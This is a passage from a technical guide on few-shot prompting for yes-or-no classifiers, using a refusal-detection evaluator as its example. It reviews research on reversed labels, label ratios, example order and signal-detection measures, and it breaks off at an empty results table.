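There are some large exceptions to these averages. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences. Several of the models were barely better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so bad examples could not lower their scores much. On a yes-or-no question, a random label is right half the time, so random labels don't show the model the rule, but they don't contradict it either. Reversing every label is a harsher test because it does contradict the rule.

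### Examples with reversed answers

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the examples but not in the answer key. A model therefore scores below 50% if it follows the reversed labels and keeps its usual score if it ignores them. With 16 examples per class, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can let examples override a label's usual meaning.

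With all labels reversed, Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below 50%, which means they were worse at following a rule that contradicted the labels' meanings. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that the model could learn the rule only from the examples. Instruction tuning helped here, with the 8-billion-parameter version scoring 9.6 points higher than the plain model of the same size. An evaluator with an unusual definition of "refusal" is somewhere between these cases, because the model has to change the meaning of a familiar word without reversing it.

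Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed both earlier accounts. They tested models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families with every number of examples from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt, and recorded probabilities as well as answers. They found that random labels made the models' predictions worse. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, random labels lowered LLaMA-2-70B's log-likelihood for the right answer by 0.51, which typically made that answer about 40% less probable. Accuracy often fell much less, because the probability of the right answer can drop a good deal without crossing the threshold. Kossen and colleagues add that the harm grows with the number of examples and the size of the model, and that Min and colleagues stopped at 16 examples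 and tested only one model above 20 billion parameters.

They also tested whether the models could tell apart private messages written by two of the paper's authors, a task no model could have met in training. Every model but one did better than chance, so these models can learn a new rule from examples alone. When the labels were reversed, the models learned to predict them at well above chance, but even with more examples their confidence levelled off below what they reached with ordinary labels. Saying in the prompt that the labels were reversed helped only at first.

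The two papers draw opposite conclusions from fairly similar results. The text-davinci-002 score of 22.5% means the model followed the reversed labels on 77.5% of items, well below the 90.3% it reached with correct labels. So even the model Wei and colleagues offer as proof of overriding did not override completely. The papers disagree mainly about small models, which did respond to reversed labels in Kossen and colleagues' study. None of the models in that study was trained on human feedback, so it doesn't show how chat models behave.

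### An override rate that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the reversal test on newer models. The study covers eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and eight tasks, with up to eight examples and five random draws of them. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the five tasks that have two possible answers:

| Task | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, 8 correct examples | Accuracy, 8 reversed examples | Answers that followed the reversed labels |
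|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 66.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% | 46.3% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 69.2% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 55.3% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

The paper's headline result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, from which it concludes that small models cannot learn reversed labels. The rate is the share of answers that match the true label and the reversed label at the same time:

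override rate = P(answer = true label and answer = reversed label).

No answer can do that, because the reversed label of a positive review is "negative", and an answer cannot be both positive and negative. The override rate would therefore be zero whether a model followed every reversed example or ignored them all. The claim that models follow reversed labels only by losing accuracy is also true by arithmetic, since the last two columns of the table must add up to 100% on a two-way task.

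With eight reversed examples, Llama gave the reversed answer on 52.6% of the SST-2 sentences, up from about 10% without examples. The effect had not levelled off by eight examples. One reversed example lowered accuracy on the film reviews by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Wei and colleagues had used 32.

Still, 52.6% falls short of a learned reversal. A figure near one half could come from a model that has become unsure about every sentence, one that answers "negative" to everything, or one that reverses fully under some draws and not at all under others. Reporting accuracy separately for positive and negative reviews in each draw would distinguish these cases. The prompt also still told the model to classify the sentiment of the review, so a model that disregarded the reversed examples was following its instruction.

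In the last row of the table, reversed examples raised accuracy by 31 points, which seems odd at first. The zero-shot score of 40.6% on a two-way question suggests that the model heavily favored one answer, and examples of either kind may have reduced that bias. The gain would then have come from the examples' format or label ratio, while the reversed rule would have worked against it.

Even smaller models can learn a reversed rule to some degree. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on tasks such as hate speech and sentiment, and scored them against an answer key reversed in the same way as the examples. All seven did better with examples than without. That improvement is easy to achieve, because a model that applies the labels' ordinary meanings gets most answers wrong under a reversed key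 when it has no examples. With the ordinary key, the models' scores clearly depended on the share of correct labels in the examples, contrary to what Min and colleagues had found.

### How prior knowledge and examples should combine

He, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning*, derive what an ideal learner would do with the examples in a yes-or-no task. They treat each item as a point in space. Yes items scatter around one centre and no items around another. The learner has a guess about both centres from training, and the examples improve the guess. For an item x, with n(yes) and n(no) examples in the prompt, the result is

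odds of yes = (n(yes) + 1) / (n(no) + 1) × N(x).

N(x) measures how much better the item fits the estimated yes centre than the no centre. Taking logarithms turns the product into the familiar sum:

log-odds of yes = ln[(n(yes) + 1) / (n(no) + 1)] + ln N(x).

The first term is the same for every item, so it is a pure response bias. It is zero when there are four yes examples and four no examples. With six yes examples and two no examples, it is ln(7/3), or 0.85, which would raise an item's probability of yes from 50% to 70%.

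The rule enters through N(x). The learner's estimate of the yes centre is a weighted average of its earlier guess and the examples:

estimated centre = (σ² × earlier guess + τ² × sum of the yes examples) / (σ² + n(yes) × τ²).

Here σ² is how widely the items scatter around their centre, and τ² is how uncertain the learner initially was about that centre. The earlier guess and the examples count equally when n(yes) equals σ²/τ². With far fewer examples the guess dominates, and with far more the examples do. A learner with firm prior beliefs (a small τ²) therefore needs many examples to outweigh them. He and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on artificial data of this kind, then gave it examples that contradicted its training. Its accuracy under the contradictory rule rose to about 87% with 20 examples.

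The derivation also suggests why Min and colleagues found little harm from random labels while Kossen and colleagues found more. With few examples, the learner relies mostly on its earlier guess, so bad labels have little effect. As the number of examples grows, random labels pull both estimated centres toward the same point, and the examples do less to distinguish one answer from the other. In the limit, the learner either gives every item the same answer or answers at random.

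Labelling errors confined to one class have a different effect. He and colleagues put 50 SST-2 examples into prompts for Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B and mislabelled some of one class, and accuracy fell on that class. A careless annotator who marks some real refusals as "No" in the examples will therefore make the model miss refusals, which looks like the model's own response bias.

The formula describes an ideal learner and leaves out the instruction, and nobody knows σ² or τ² for a real model answering a real question. The sign of the count term also depends on training. When He and colleagues trained their transformer only on prompts with equal numbers of each label and then showed it all positive examples, it answered "negative" with great confidence, which moved the prompt back toward an even split.

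### A model that almost never says yes

The case for showing examples is strongest when zero-shot prompting fails outright. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked three models whether a Turkish sentence contains a light verb construction, a semi-idiomatic phrase in which the verb carries little of the meaning. "Ali gave Ayşe inspiration" contains one, because it means that he inspired her, but "Ali gave Ayşe a pen" does not. The test set has 49 sentences with a light verb construction and 98 without, half of which use the same verbs literally.

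Karakaş and Şimşek compared three prompts: one without examples, one with an idiomatic and a literal example for the verb pattern, and a longer one with such pairs for several verbs. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts, with the same correction for extreme rates as before.

| Model and prompt | Idioms found (of 49) | False positives (of 98) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
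| GPT-OSS-20B, zero-shot | 3 | 3 | 67% | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, one pair | 41 | 18 | 82% | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, several pairs | 42 | 16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, zero-shot | 6 | 11 | 63% | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one pair | 24 | 2 | 82% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, several pairs | 35 | 7 | 86% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, zero-shot | 0 | 3 | 65% | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one pair | 43 | 61 | 54% | 0.8 | −0.7 |
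| Llama-3.1-8B, several pairs | 43 | 43 | 67% | 1.3 | −0.5 |

Without examples, all three models answered "no" to almost everything. They still scored 63% to 67% because two thirds of the correct answers are "no". Examples largely ended this, but Llama then answered "yes" too often. With one pair of examples, it wrongly labeled 61 of the 98 ordinary sentences as idioms, and its accuracy fell below its zero-shot score even though it found 43 idioms, up from 0. With several pairs, it scored 67%, the same as a program that always answers "no", but its errors were entirely different.

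Karakaş and Şimşek interpret the examples mainly as moving the models' decision boundary. The counts suggest that the models also learned from the examples what the annotators meant by an idiom. Without examples, GPT-OSS-20B found three idioms and gave three false positives. If it had been as good at telling the sentences apart as it was with one pair of examples, it would have found about half of the idioms with the same number of false positives. Its zero-shot d′ is imprecise because it rests on a handful of yes answers, but that imprecision is too small to explain the rise from 0.3 to 1.8.

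Few-shot prompts also scored higher than zero-shot prompts on a measure that needs no threshold. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* tested whether models could decide which medical papers belong in a systematic review. Over 15 datasets, the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards ranking the relevant papers first, averaged a little over 0.4 for the best zero-shot set-ups and nearly 0.5 for the best few-shot ones. A constant bias toward yes would not change that ranking. Some of the gain may come from choosing examples that resemble the paper under review.

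In both cases the correct answer depended on somebody's labelling policy. Çelebi and Penczynski's promise task is consistent with this, since worked examples helped and a fuller written definition did not. Correct examples raised Llama's score by only 1 to 2 points on film reviews, where any reader can tell what "positive" means.

### How many examples

For a yes-or-no question, the first examples provide most of the benefit. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which uses language models to detect illicit promotion, found that most models levelled off at about 16 to 32 examples when choosing between two classes. With more classes, they kept improving, which makes sense because each class needs its own examples.

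Prompts can now hold hundreds of examples. *AdapShot* (2026) reviews work showing that adding this many improves performance substantially and makes their order matter less. The gains continue longest on tasks with many labels. It also cites a finding that some models get worse once the examples exceed about 16,000 tokens, if the task requires learning from all of them and not just finding the most similar one. Yes-or-no questions have the fewest possible labels, so they should benefit least from hundreds of examples, unless the rule for answering is complicated.

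Giving a model only a few examples can also lower its score. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight examples in the prompt. They scored the answers by F1, which combines false positives with misses, averaged over the topics. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.53 without examples to 0.86 with one, then fell to 0.55 with eight. Llama-3.3-70B did best without examples, at 0.91, and fell to 0.64 with two. Two examples can show at most two of the four topics, which may account for part of that fall. A single example on a yes-or-no test has the same problem, because it shows only one of the two answers.

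Those figures are less reliable than they look. Dwivedi and Soni tested each number of examples with only one fixed set, so they cannot separate the effect of having two examples from the effect of having those particular two. They also cut off every answer after 20 tokens. Their first scoring script failed to recognise many of Llama-3.3-70B's answers, and correcting it raised some of the model's scores as much as threefold.

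The best number of examples also differs between current model families. *QCalEval* (2026) asked 17 models to classify plots from the calibration of quantum computers into five types. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro improved from 44.4 without examples to 84.7 with five. All five Qwen3.5 models, including the largest, with 397 billion parameters, did best with one example and got worse with more. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found that larger models generally gained more from extra examples, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 improved at four examples and declined at 16. Both tests used images, which take up far more of the prompt than short texts do, but *QCalEval* found that prompt length alone did not explain the decline.

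### Reasoning models

Recent models can still learn a rule from examples when they have no other source for it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) had models work out the layout of an invented network of fruit names. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy after 32 examples, and Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus also improved. The models could not have learned the answer in training because the network existed only in the prompt.

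Examples often lower a model's accuracy on problems it can already solve by reasoning. *Absurd World* (2026) tests logic in altered versions of everyday situations. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved every item without examples, but its accuracy fell to between 0.88 and 0.98 with them, depending on the version. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages, found that three examples lowered scores in mathematics and science but improved question answering and summarisation for most models. It attributes the lower scores to examples that showed only the answers, so the models copied the format and skipped the working.

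Including worked solutions in the examples does not reliably fix this. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested five reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families with detailed solutions chosen for their relevance to each problem. The models still did worse than with no examples, even those trained on solutions in the same style.

How far this carries over to yes-or-no judgements is uncertain. The examples in such a prompt are nearly always bare answers, so they could suppress reasoning in the same way, but classification seems to need less reasoning. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared ways of prompting for reasoning on five text-classification datasets, without giving examples. Step-by-step reasoning typically added only 1 to 3 points in large models, so an example that suppressed it would lower their scores only slightly. A model with built-in reasoning may also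 reason before answering, whatever the examples look like.

*TransMode-LLM* (2026) tests something closer to an ordinary classification task, predicting how people travel. One to five examples usually gave the best results, and the paper suggests that strong reasoning models may need none. However, the comparison favours examples because it sets each model's best score across several numbers of examples against a single zero-shot score. The best of several noisy scores will tend to beat one noisy score even if the examples have no effect.

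None of these studies tests a current reasoning model with and without examples and reports false positives and false negatives separately. The best evidence on how examples affect each kind of error still comes from models of 20 billion parameters or fewer.

### What laboratories do, and how to decide

Evaluators began showing examples because base models could not reliably answer a bare question. They gave the models three to eight or more examples to continue from, and five became customary for MMLU and eight for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Tülu and Olmo models, said in a 2026 lecture that his team still used a mixture of zero-shot and few-shot evaluations when it trained Tülu 3 in the summer of 2024 (Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*). By his account, everyone had moved to zero-shot by early 2025. He now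 calls using several examples "very rare" for models that have been through post-training, except on tasks that the training did not cover.

Zero-shot prompting removes one source of variation, because there is no example set to choose, and it matches how people use chat models. It does not remove response bias, as the Turkish sentences show. Lambert's exception matters for an in-house definition of refusal, which no model's training covered exactly.

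An evaluator can decide whether to show examples by testing the model on a few hundred labelled replies, kept separate from both the examples and the final test. The evaluator runs the model on these replies first zero-shot and then with examples, recording the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the share of unreadable answers each time. If the true-positive rate rises from 0.595 to 0.80 and the false-positive rate from 0.075 to 0.20, accuracy on a balanced set rises from 76% to 80%, but d′ stays at 1.68, so the examples have only moved the criterion. Changing the threshold would do the same without examples, provided that the model's probabilities are available. If the true-positive rate rises to 0.80 while the false-positive rate stays at 0.075, d′ rises to 2.28, and the examples have improved the model's ability to distinguish refusals from other replies.

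To find out what the gain came from, the evaluator can do another run with the same examples in the same order but with the answers shuffled among them. This preserves the format, the texts and the label ratio but breaks the link between reply and answer. With only a few examples, the evaluator needs several different shuffles, because a single one may leave most of the answers where they were. If the gain remains, the model was not using the rule, and a clearer instruction about the answer format may work just as well. If the gain disappears, the examples convey something about refusals that the written definition leaves out, and the evaluator can try to put it into words or keep the examples.

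## Setting the ratio and order of yes and no examples

Four examples for a yes-or-no question can include from zero to four yes answers, and the same four can appear in 24 orders. In early experiments, these choices could make the difference between a model doing well and doing no better than guessing. Later models are usually less sensitive to them, but much of the later work measured only accuracy, which can stay the same while the share of yes answers changes.

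### What happened with GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues mainly tested a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They put four labelled film-review sentences in the prompt and asked whether another sentence was positive or negative. They tried every order of the examples in each of ten such sets. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

They attributed such swings to three biases. The first, majority label bias, is a tendency to favor the most frequent answer in the prompt. The extreme case is a prompt with only one example. On a task with 14 topics, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no example to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that example's topic.

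The second, recency bias, is a tendency to repeat the answers nearest the end of the prompt. With two positive examples followed by two negative ones, the model heavily favoured "negative". With three positive examples followed by one negative, nearly 90% of its answers were negative, so the last example outweighed the other three. In a fact-recall task, the model also repeated the answer from the first of four examples 8.5 percentage points too often and the answer from the fourth 16.1 points too often.

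The third bias, common token bias, makes the model favour words that are frequent in its training text. On the 14-topic task, where every topic was equally common, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". This bias comes from the answer words, so an even label ratio doesn't cancel it.

Recency does not fully explain the effect of order, and evaluators can't rely on a single safe arrangement. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes and found that no label pattern was reliably good. Two positive and two negative examples give six label patterns, such as PPNN or PNPN, and 24 orders in all. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Across the 24 orders, the scores of the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a rank correlation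 of only 0.05.

With most of the failing orders, the model gave nearly every input the same answer, as it would if its threshold were misplaced. Lu and colleagues applied Zhao and colleagues' correction, which estimates the bias from an empty input such as "N/A". Average accuracy rose, but the orders still differed a good deal, so order must have changed more than a constant bias. Using a larger model reduced the differences only on some tasks. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation of accuracy across orders was 0.6 points on film reviews and 7.3 points on judging whether a sentence is subjective.

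### Skewed ratios in instruction-tuned models

Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2023) argued in *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?* that the majority effect had been overstated. They trained five open models to follow instructions, then varied the share of yes examples from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The prompts held 50 examples for BoolQ, without its Wikipedia passages, and 10 for RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another. They scored each model by F1, averaged over the two answers and weighted by how common each one is, and counted how many of the 11 ratios kept the model within 10% of its own best score.

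| Ratios within 10% of the best score (of 11) | BoolQ, no instruction | BoolQ, with instruction | RTE, no instruction | RTE, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama-7B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| MPT-7B | 5 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| OpenLlama-13B | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| MPT-30B | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Falcon-40B | 6 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

Adding a written instruction made every model steadier, mostly at the extreme ratios. Presumably, a model relies less on the labels to infer the task when the instruction states it. With the instruction, larger models were generally steadier than smaller ones.

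However, a model can count as robust on this measure even when the ratio changes many of its answers. The refusal classifier from the first section has a d′ of 1.68. If a skewed prompt moved its c from 0 to −0.6, its false-positive rate would double from 20% to 40%. Its weighted F1 would fall only from 0.80 to 0.79 at BoolQ's base rate of 62%, and to 0.75 on RTE, where half the answers are yes. Both are within 10% of the best score, so the model would count as robust on both datasets.

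*BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether photographs of skin lesions showed cancer, and asked the first two whether chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. With the number of examples held constant, the share of positive answers rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples. All three models date from 2024, and comparable measurements on the frontier models of 2026 are lacking.

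The models also picked up ratios within groups of patients. When the examples showed more cancer among patients with one skin tone than another, the models' answers differed between the two groups by up to about 30 points. On the X-rays, where the models were poor at telling men from women, the gap between the sexes was about 10 points. A refusal prompt could have the same problem. If half the examples are refusals of medical questions and the other half are answers to cooking questions, the overall ratio is even, but the model may learn to refuse medical questions in general.

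A skewed set of examples can shift a model's answers without fully determining them. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) reports on a survey simulation in which models chose between numbered options. Option 2 made up 82% of the answers when every example showed option 2, and still made up 58% when every example showed a different option.

### One example, or several with the same answer

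A one-shot prompt can't have an even ratio, so it is the simplest test of whether the label matters. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) gave five small instruction-tuned models one example, drawn at random ten times for each label. Two of their datasets have two possible answers. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in SciTail, it judges whether a science statement follows from a text. The label made a significant difference at the 0.05 level in three of the ten comparisons on these datasets: Llama 3.1 on QNLI, and Gemma 2 and Phi 4 on SciTail. All three models scored better with the entailment (yes) example. Mistral showed no significant effect on any dataset.

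The evidence is stronger for Llama 3.1 and Phi 4 than for Gemma 2. For the first two, p was 0.005, the lowest value this test gives with ten draws, so the yes example must have won in all ten. For Gemma 2, p was 0.047. Ten independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 when there is no effect.

Yes examples may help Phi 4 on SciTail because they offset its lean toward no. This is a simpler explanation than the one Dikaios and colleagues suggest, which is that yes examples carry more useful information. Without examples, Phi 4's share of yes answers was 36 points away from the true share, and its macro-F1 (the unweighted average of the F1 scores for yes and no) was 0.41. A program that always answered no would be 37 points off and score 0.39, so Phi 4 was probably answering no almost every time. One yes example cut the gap to 18 points, while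 one no example cut it only to 31. If this explanation is right, a yes example would hurt a model that already says yes too often.

The study's results don't settle how many examples to use. On the two-answer tasks, the number that gave the best score ranged from one (Llama 3.1) to 15 (Gemma 2 on QNLI). Phi 4 gained the most over its zero-shot score, rising from 0.41 to 0.75 on SciTail with five examples. Mistral rose only from 0.725 to 0.728. These gains again compare the best of several settings with a single zero-shot run. The number of examples is also confounded with the ratio, because three, five or 15 examples can't be split evenly between two answers.

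Prompts in which every example has the same answer are worse than skewed ones. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on sorting descriptions into "dog" and "cat", with eight examples in each prompt. When all eight examples were cats, the models recognised at most 12% of the dogs, compared with 51% to 86% with a balanced prompt. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on dogs fell most when the last dog example was replaced with a cat, from 42% to zero.

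The gap between balanced and one-sided prompts depends on the prompt format. Two instruction-tuned models behaved much like the base models when Liu gave them plain text. With the chat formatting they were trained on, the gap shrank to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the one-sided prompt did better by one measure. An evaluator who tests a chat model with plain text may therefore record a bias that the model's users would rarely see.

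Liu also replaced one of the eight examples with a dog. This changed nothing when the dog came first, but raised accuracy on dogs from 0% to 100% when it came last, which is strong evidence of recency bias. Liu recommends ending every prompt with a differing example as a defence, but the evidence for this remedy is weak because Liu scored only the dogs. A model that had switched to repeating the last label would also get 100% on dogs, while calling every cat a dog.

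### Order in newer models

Recency bias is not inevitable. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters use labelled examples. Some attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, find examples resembling the new item and copy their labels. In Qwen3-4B these heads give more weight to recent examples, with a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 in log-odds between the first and the last. About two dozen other heads make whichever label came last less likely. When Gao and Gao disabled these, the model's answers were biased towards the most recent label. With both groups active, the order of twelve examples made no difference on average.

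On half of the individual prompts, though, reordering the examples moved the log-odds of the right answer by more than 1, enough to change a probability from 50% to 73%. Order can therefore affect a given item even when the average lean toward the last label is zero.

Order now seems to have a modest effect on overall accuracy. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, using ten example sets in ten orders each. Changing the order gave a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and changing the examples gave 2.3. GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to the order (2.3) than to the examples (2.0). With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten orders would typically be about 6 points apart, far less than the 39 points that Zhao and colleagues saw. However, none of the tasks in *Order Matters* had yes-or-no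 answers, and a shift toward one of four or more topics reduces accuracy less than a shift toward one of two answers.

*Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning* (Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of ordering examples, including on two-answer tasks. Three instruction-tuned models received equal numbers of examples per class, either alternating between classes or grouped by class. Alternating, starting with the most common class in the dataset, worked best on average, but it beat a random order by only 0.5 to 1.5 points. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, each model did best with a different arrangement. Scores on that test varied across arrangements by 4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1 point for Llama-3.3-70B. On sarcasm detection, they varied by 7 points for the smaller model and 3 for the larger.

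With chat models, an evaluator also has to choose where to put the block of examples. It can go in the system prompt or in the user's message, before or after the item to be judged. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested the same five examples in four positions on ten open models. The start of the system prompt was usually best, and the end of the user's message, after the item, was usually worst. On a news-topic task, moving the examples changed up to 45.5% of the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Larger models generally changed fewer answers on classification tasks like this one. On an inference task, moving the examples from the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but under 10% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The ranking of positions didn't hold in every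 case, so an evaluator should pick one and report it.

The order of the parts within an item can matter more than either of these. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that, across 21 models, accuracy was 14.7 points higher when the passage came before the question and answer options than when it came after. Instruction tuning barely narrowed the gap, which was still 14.1 points, and adding five examples raised accuracy in the worse order by only 3.1 points. The refusal prompt already uses the better order because it puts the reply before the question.

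### Searching for a good order

Since some orders beat others, several methods try to find the best one. Lu and colleagues' method needs no labelled test items. The model first writes new texts in the style of the examples. The evaluator then runs every candidate order on those texts and keeps the one whose answers are most evenly spread. If an order leads the model to answer yes to a share p of the texts, its score is the entropy

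H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is highest, at 0.69, when p is one half, and falls to 0.33 when p is 0.9. For the largest GPT-2 on film reviews, this raised mean accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%, compared with 86.1% for orders chosen with knowledge of the test answers. A later method, which *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) summarises, also begins by discarding orders that produce lopsided answers, then picks the order with the greatest effect on the item at hand.

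Both methods assume that a good prompt gives balanced answers. That is reasonable when the texts are balanced, as they should be if they imitate an even set of examples. But if 5% of replies in real traffic are refusals, the same rule would favour an example order that flags half of all replies as refusals.

An evaluator who has labelled items can instead choose the order that gives the highest accuracy on them. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 orders on a separate development set. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach 98% of the best order's accuracy, and using more than about 250 labelled items brought little further gain. A good order for one mathematics dataset was no better than average on another.

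This kind of search is riskier in benchmarking than in ordinary use, because an order tuned on one model may work poorly for its competitor, as the near-zero correlation between the two GPT-3 sizes shows. The comparison then partly depends on which model the order was tuned on. Tuning separately for each model is fairer, but it gives each model's score under its best prompt rather than a typical one. Where the model's probabilities are available, 250 labelled items could also be used to set the threshold directly, which deals with the lopsided answers without a search.

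Averaging over orders is simpler. An evaluator with two yes and two no examples can run the test once in the order yes-no-no-yes and once in the order no-yes-yes-no, then average the results. Each position holds each answer once across the two runs, so a steady preference for the first or last label shifts the model's answers toward yes in one run and toward no in the other.

### An even ratio or the base rate

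The argument for matching the examples to the base rate is that the match gives the model accurate information about how common each answer is. For the ideal learner that He and colleagues describe, 31 yes and 19 no examples, which are BoolQ's proportions, add 0.47 to the log-odds of yes. The true log-odds of yes in BoolQ are 0.49, so the learner would begin each item with almost exactly the right expectation. Similarly, a company that has been checking its chatbot's replies for months knows roughly how many are refusals, and could use that rate to set the ratio of examples for its classifier. Xu and colleagues advise matching the ratio to the population the model will face, both overall and within each group of patients.

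Real models don't weigh this information as the ideal learner would. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on judging whether steps in a chain of reasoning were correct. The prompts contained 128 to 1,024 examples, of which 66% to 95% were correct steps. Balanced accuracy averaged only 59.9%.

One of their cases has figures detailed enough to show the size of the lean. Qwen3.5-27B saw 689 examples of tracking objects through a series of swaps, and 77% of the examples were correct steps, as were 77% of the 462 test steps. The model accepted 98% of the correct steps but rejected only 42 of the 104 incorrect ones. With "correct" as the yes answer, that is a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of about −1.1. The cut-off that gives the highest accuracy at a base rate π is

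best c = ln[(1 − π) / π] / d′,

which comes to about −0.7 here. So the model leaned toward "correct" further than the base rate justified. Overall accuracy hardly registers this. It was 85%, and the best cut-off would have added only about a point. The examples did contain what was needed to do better, because a separate statistical model given the same 689 examples rejected 93 of the 104 incorrect steps. Mo and colleagues ran no prompt with an even ratio, so the skewed examples may be only part of the cause.

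Matching the base rate also works poorly with few examples. If 20% of replies are refusals and the evaluator draws four examples at random, the prompt will contain no refusals 41% of the time, and Liu's models failed under that condition. At a base rate of 5%, even a deliberately matched prompt needs 20 examples to include a single refusal, and a model can learn little from one example about what counts as a refusal.

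An even ratio avoids that problem and gives the model equal evidence about both answers. In Szczęsny and colleagues' most unbalanced dataset, which consists of tweets sorted by emotion, the rarest class made up 9% of the items. Compared with random sampling, using equal numbers of examples per class raised the F1 for that class by 3 to 7 points in the two smaller models and by at most 2 points in Llama-3.3-70B. But an even prompt can also suggest that half of all replies are refusals, which leads to more false alarms when refusals are rare.

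Whether to use an even ratio or one matched to the test set depends on the purpose of the test. A benchmark that compares models should use an even ratio, because a matched one builds the test set's accidental proportion of yes answers into the prompt and favors whichever model responds best to it. Someone testing a classifier for one known stream of replies should use the same prompt the classifier will have in practice, including a matched ratio if that is the plan.

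A third option is to use equal numbers of yes and no examples and adjust for the base rate afterwards. If 20% of replies are refusals, the correction adds ln(0.2 / 0.8), or −1.39, to the log-odds of a refusal, which is equivalent to raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80. This works only if the probabilities are available and well calibrated. The base rate can instead be stated in the instruction, but in Laubrock's experiment the base models reacted far too little to such a sentence and most of the post-trained models reacted far too much.

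### Testing the refusal prompt

To see how much the ratio matters for a particular model, the evaluator can run the refusal prompt with one, two and three yes examples out of four. Each draw starts with three refusals and three other replies. The 1:3 prompt uses one of the refusals and all three other replies, the 2:2 prompt uses two of each, and the 3:1 prompt uses all three refusals and one other reply. The prompts in a draw then share most of their content. There are 14 possible label patterns:

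```
1:3   YNNN  NYNN  NNYN  NNNY
2:2   YYNN  YNYN  YNNY  NYYN  NYNY  NNYY
3:1   YYYN  YYNY  YNYY  NYYY
```

Ten draws make 140 runs, all on the same few hundred labelled replies, half of which are refusals. Evaluators with a smaller budget can run a random selection of the patterns.

Shuffling doesn't fully separate ratio from order. The last example is a refusal in a quarter of the 1:3 patterns, half of the 2:2 patterns and three quarters of the 3:1 patterns, so a model that merely copied the last answer would appear to respond to the ratio. Sorting the runs by their last example avoids the confusion. For a model with a d′ of 1.68, the averages might look like this:

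| Ratio (yes:no) | Last example | c | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
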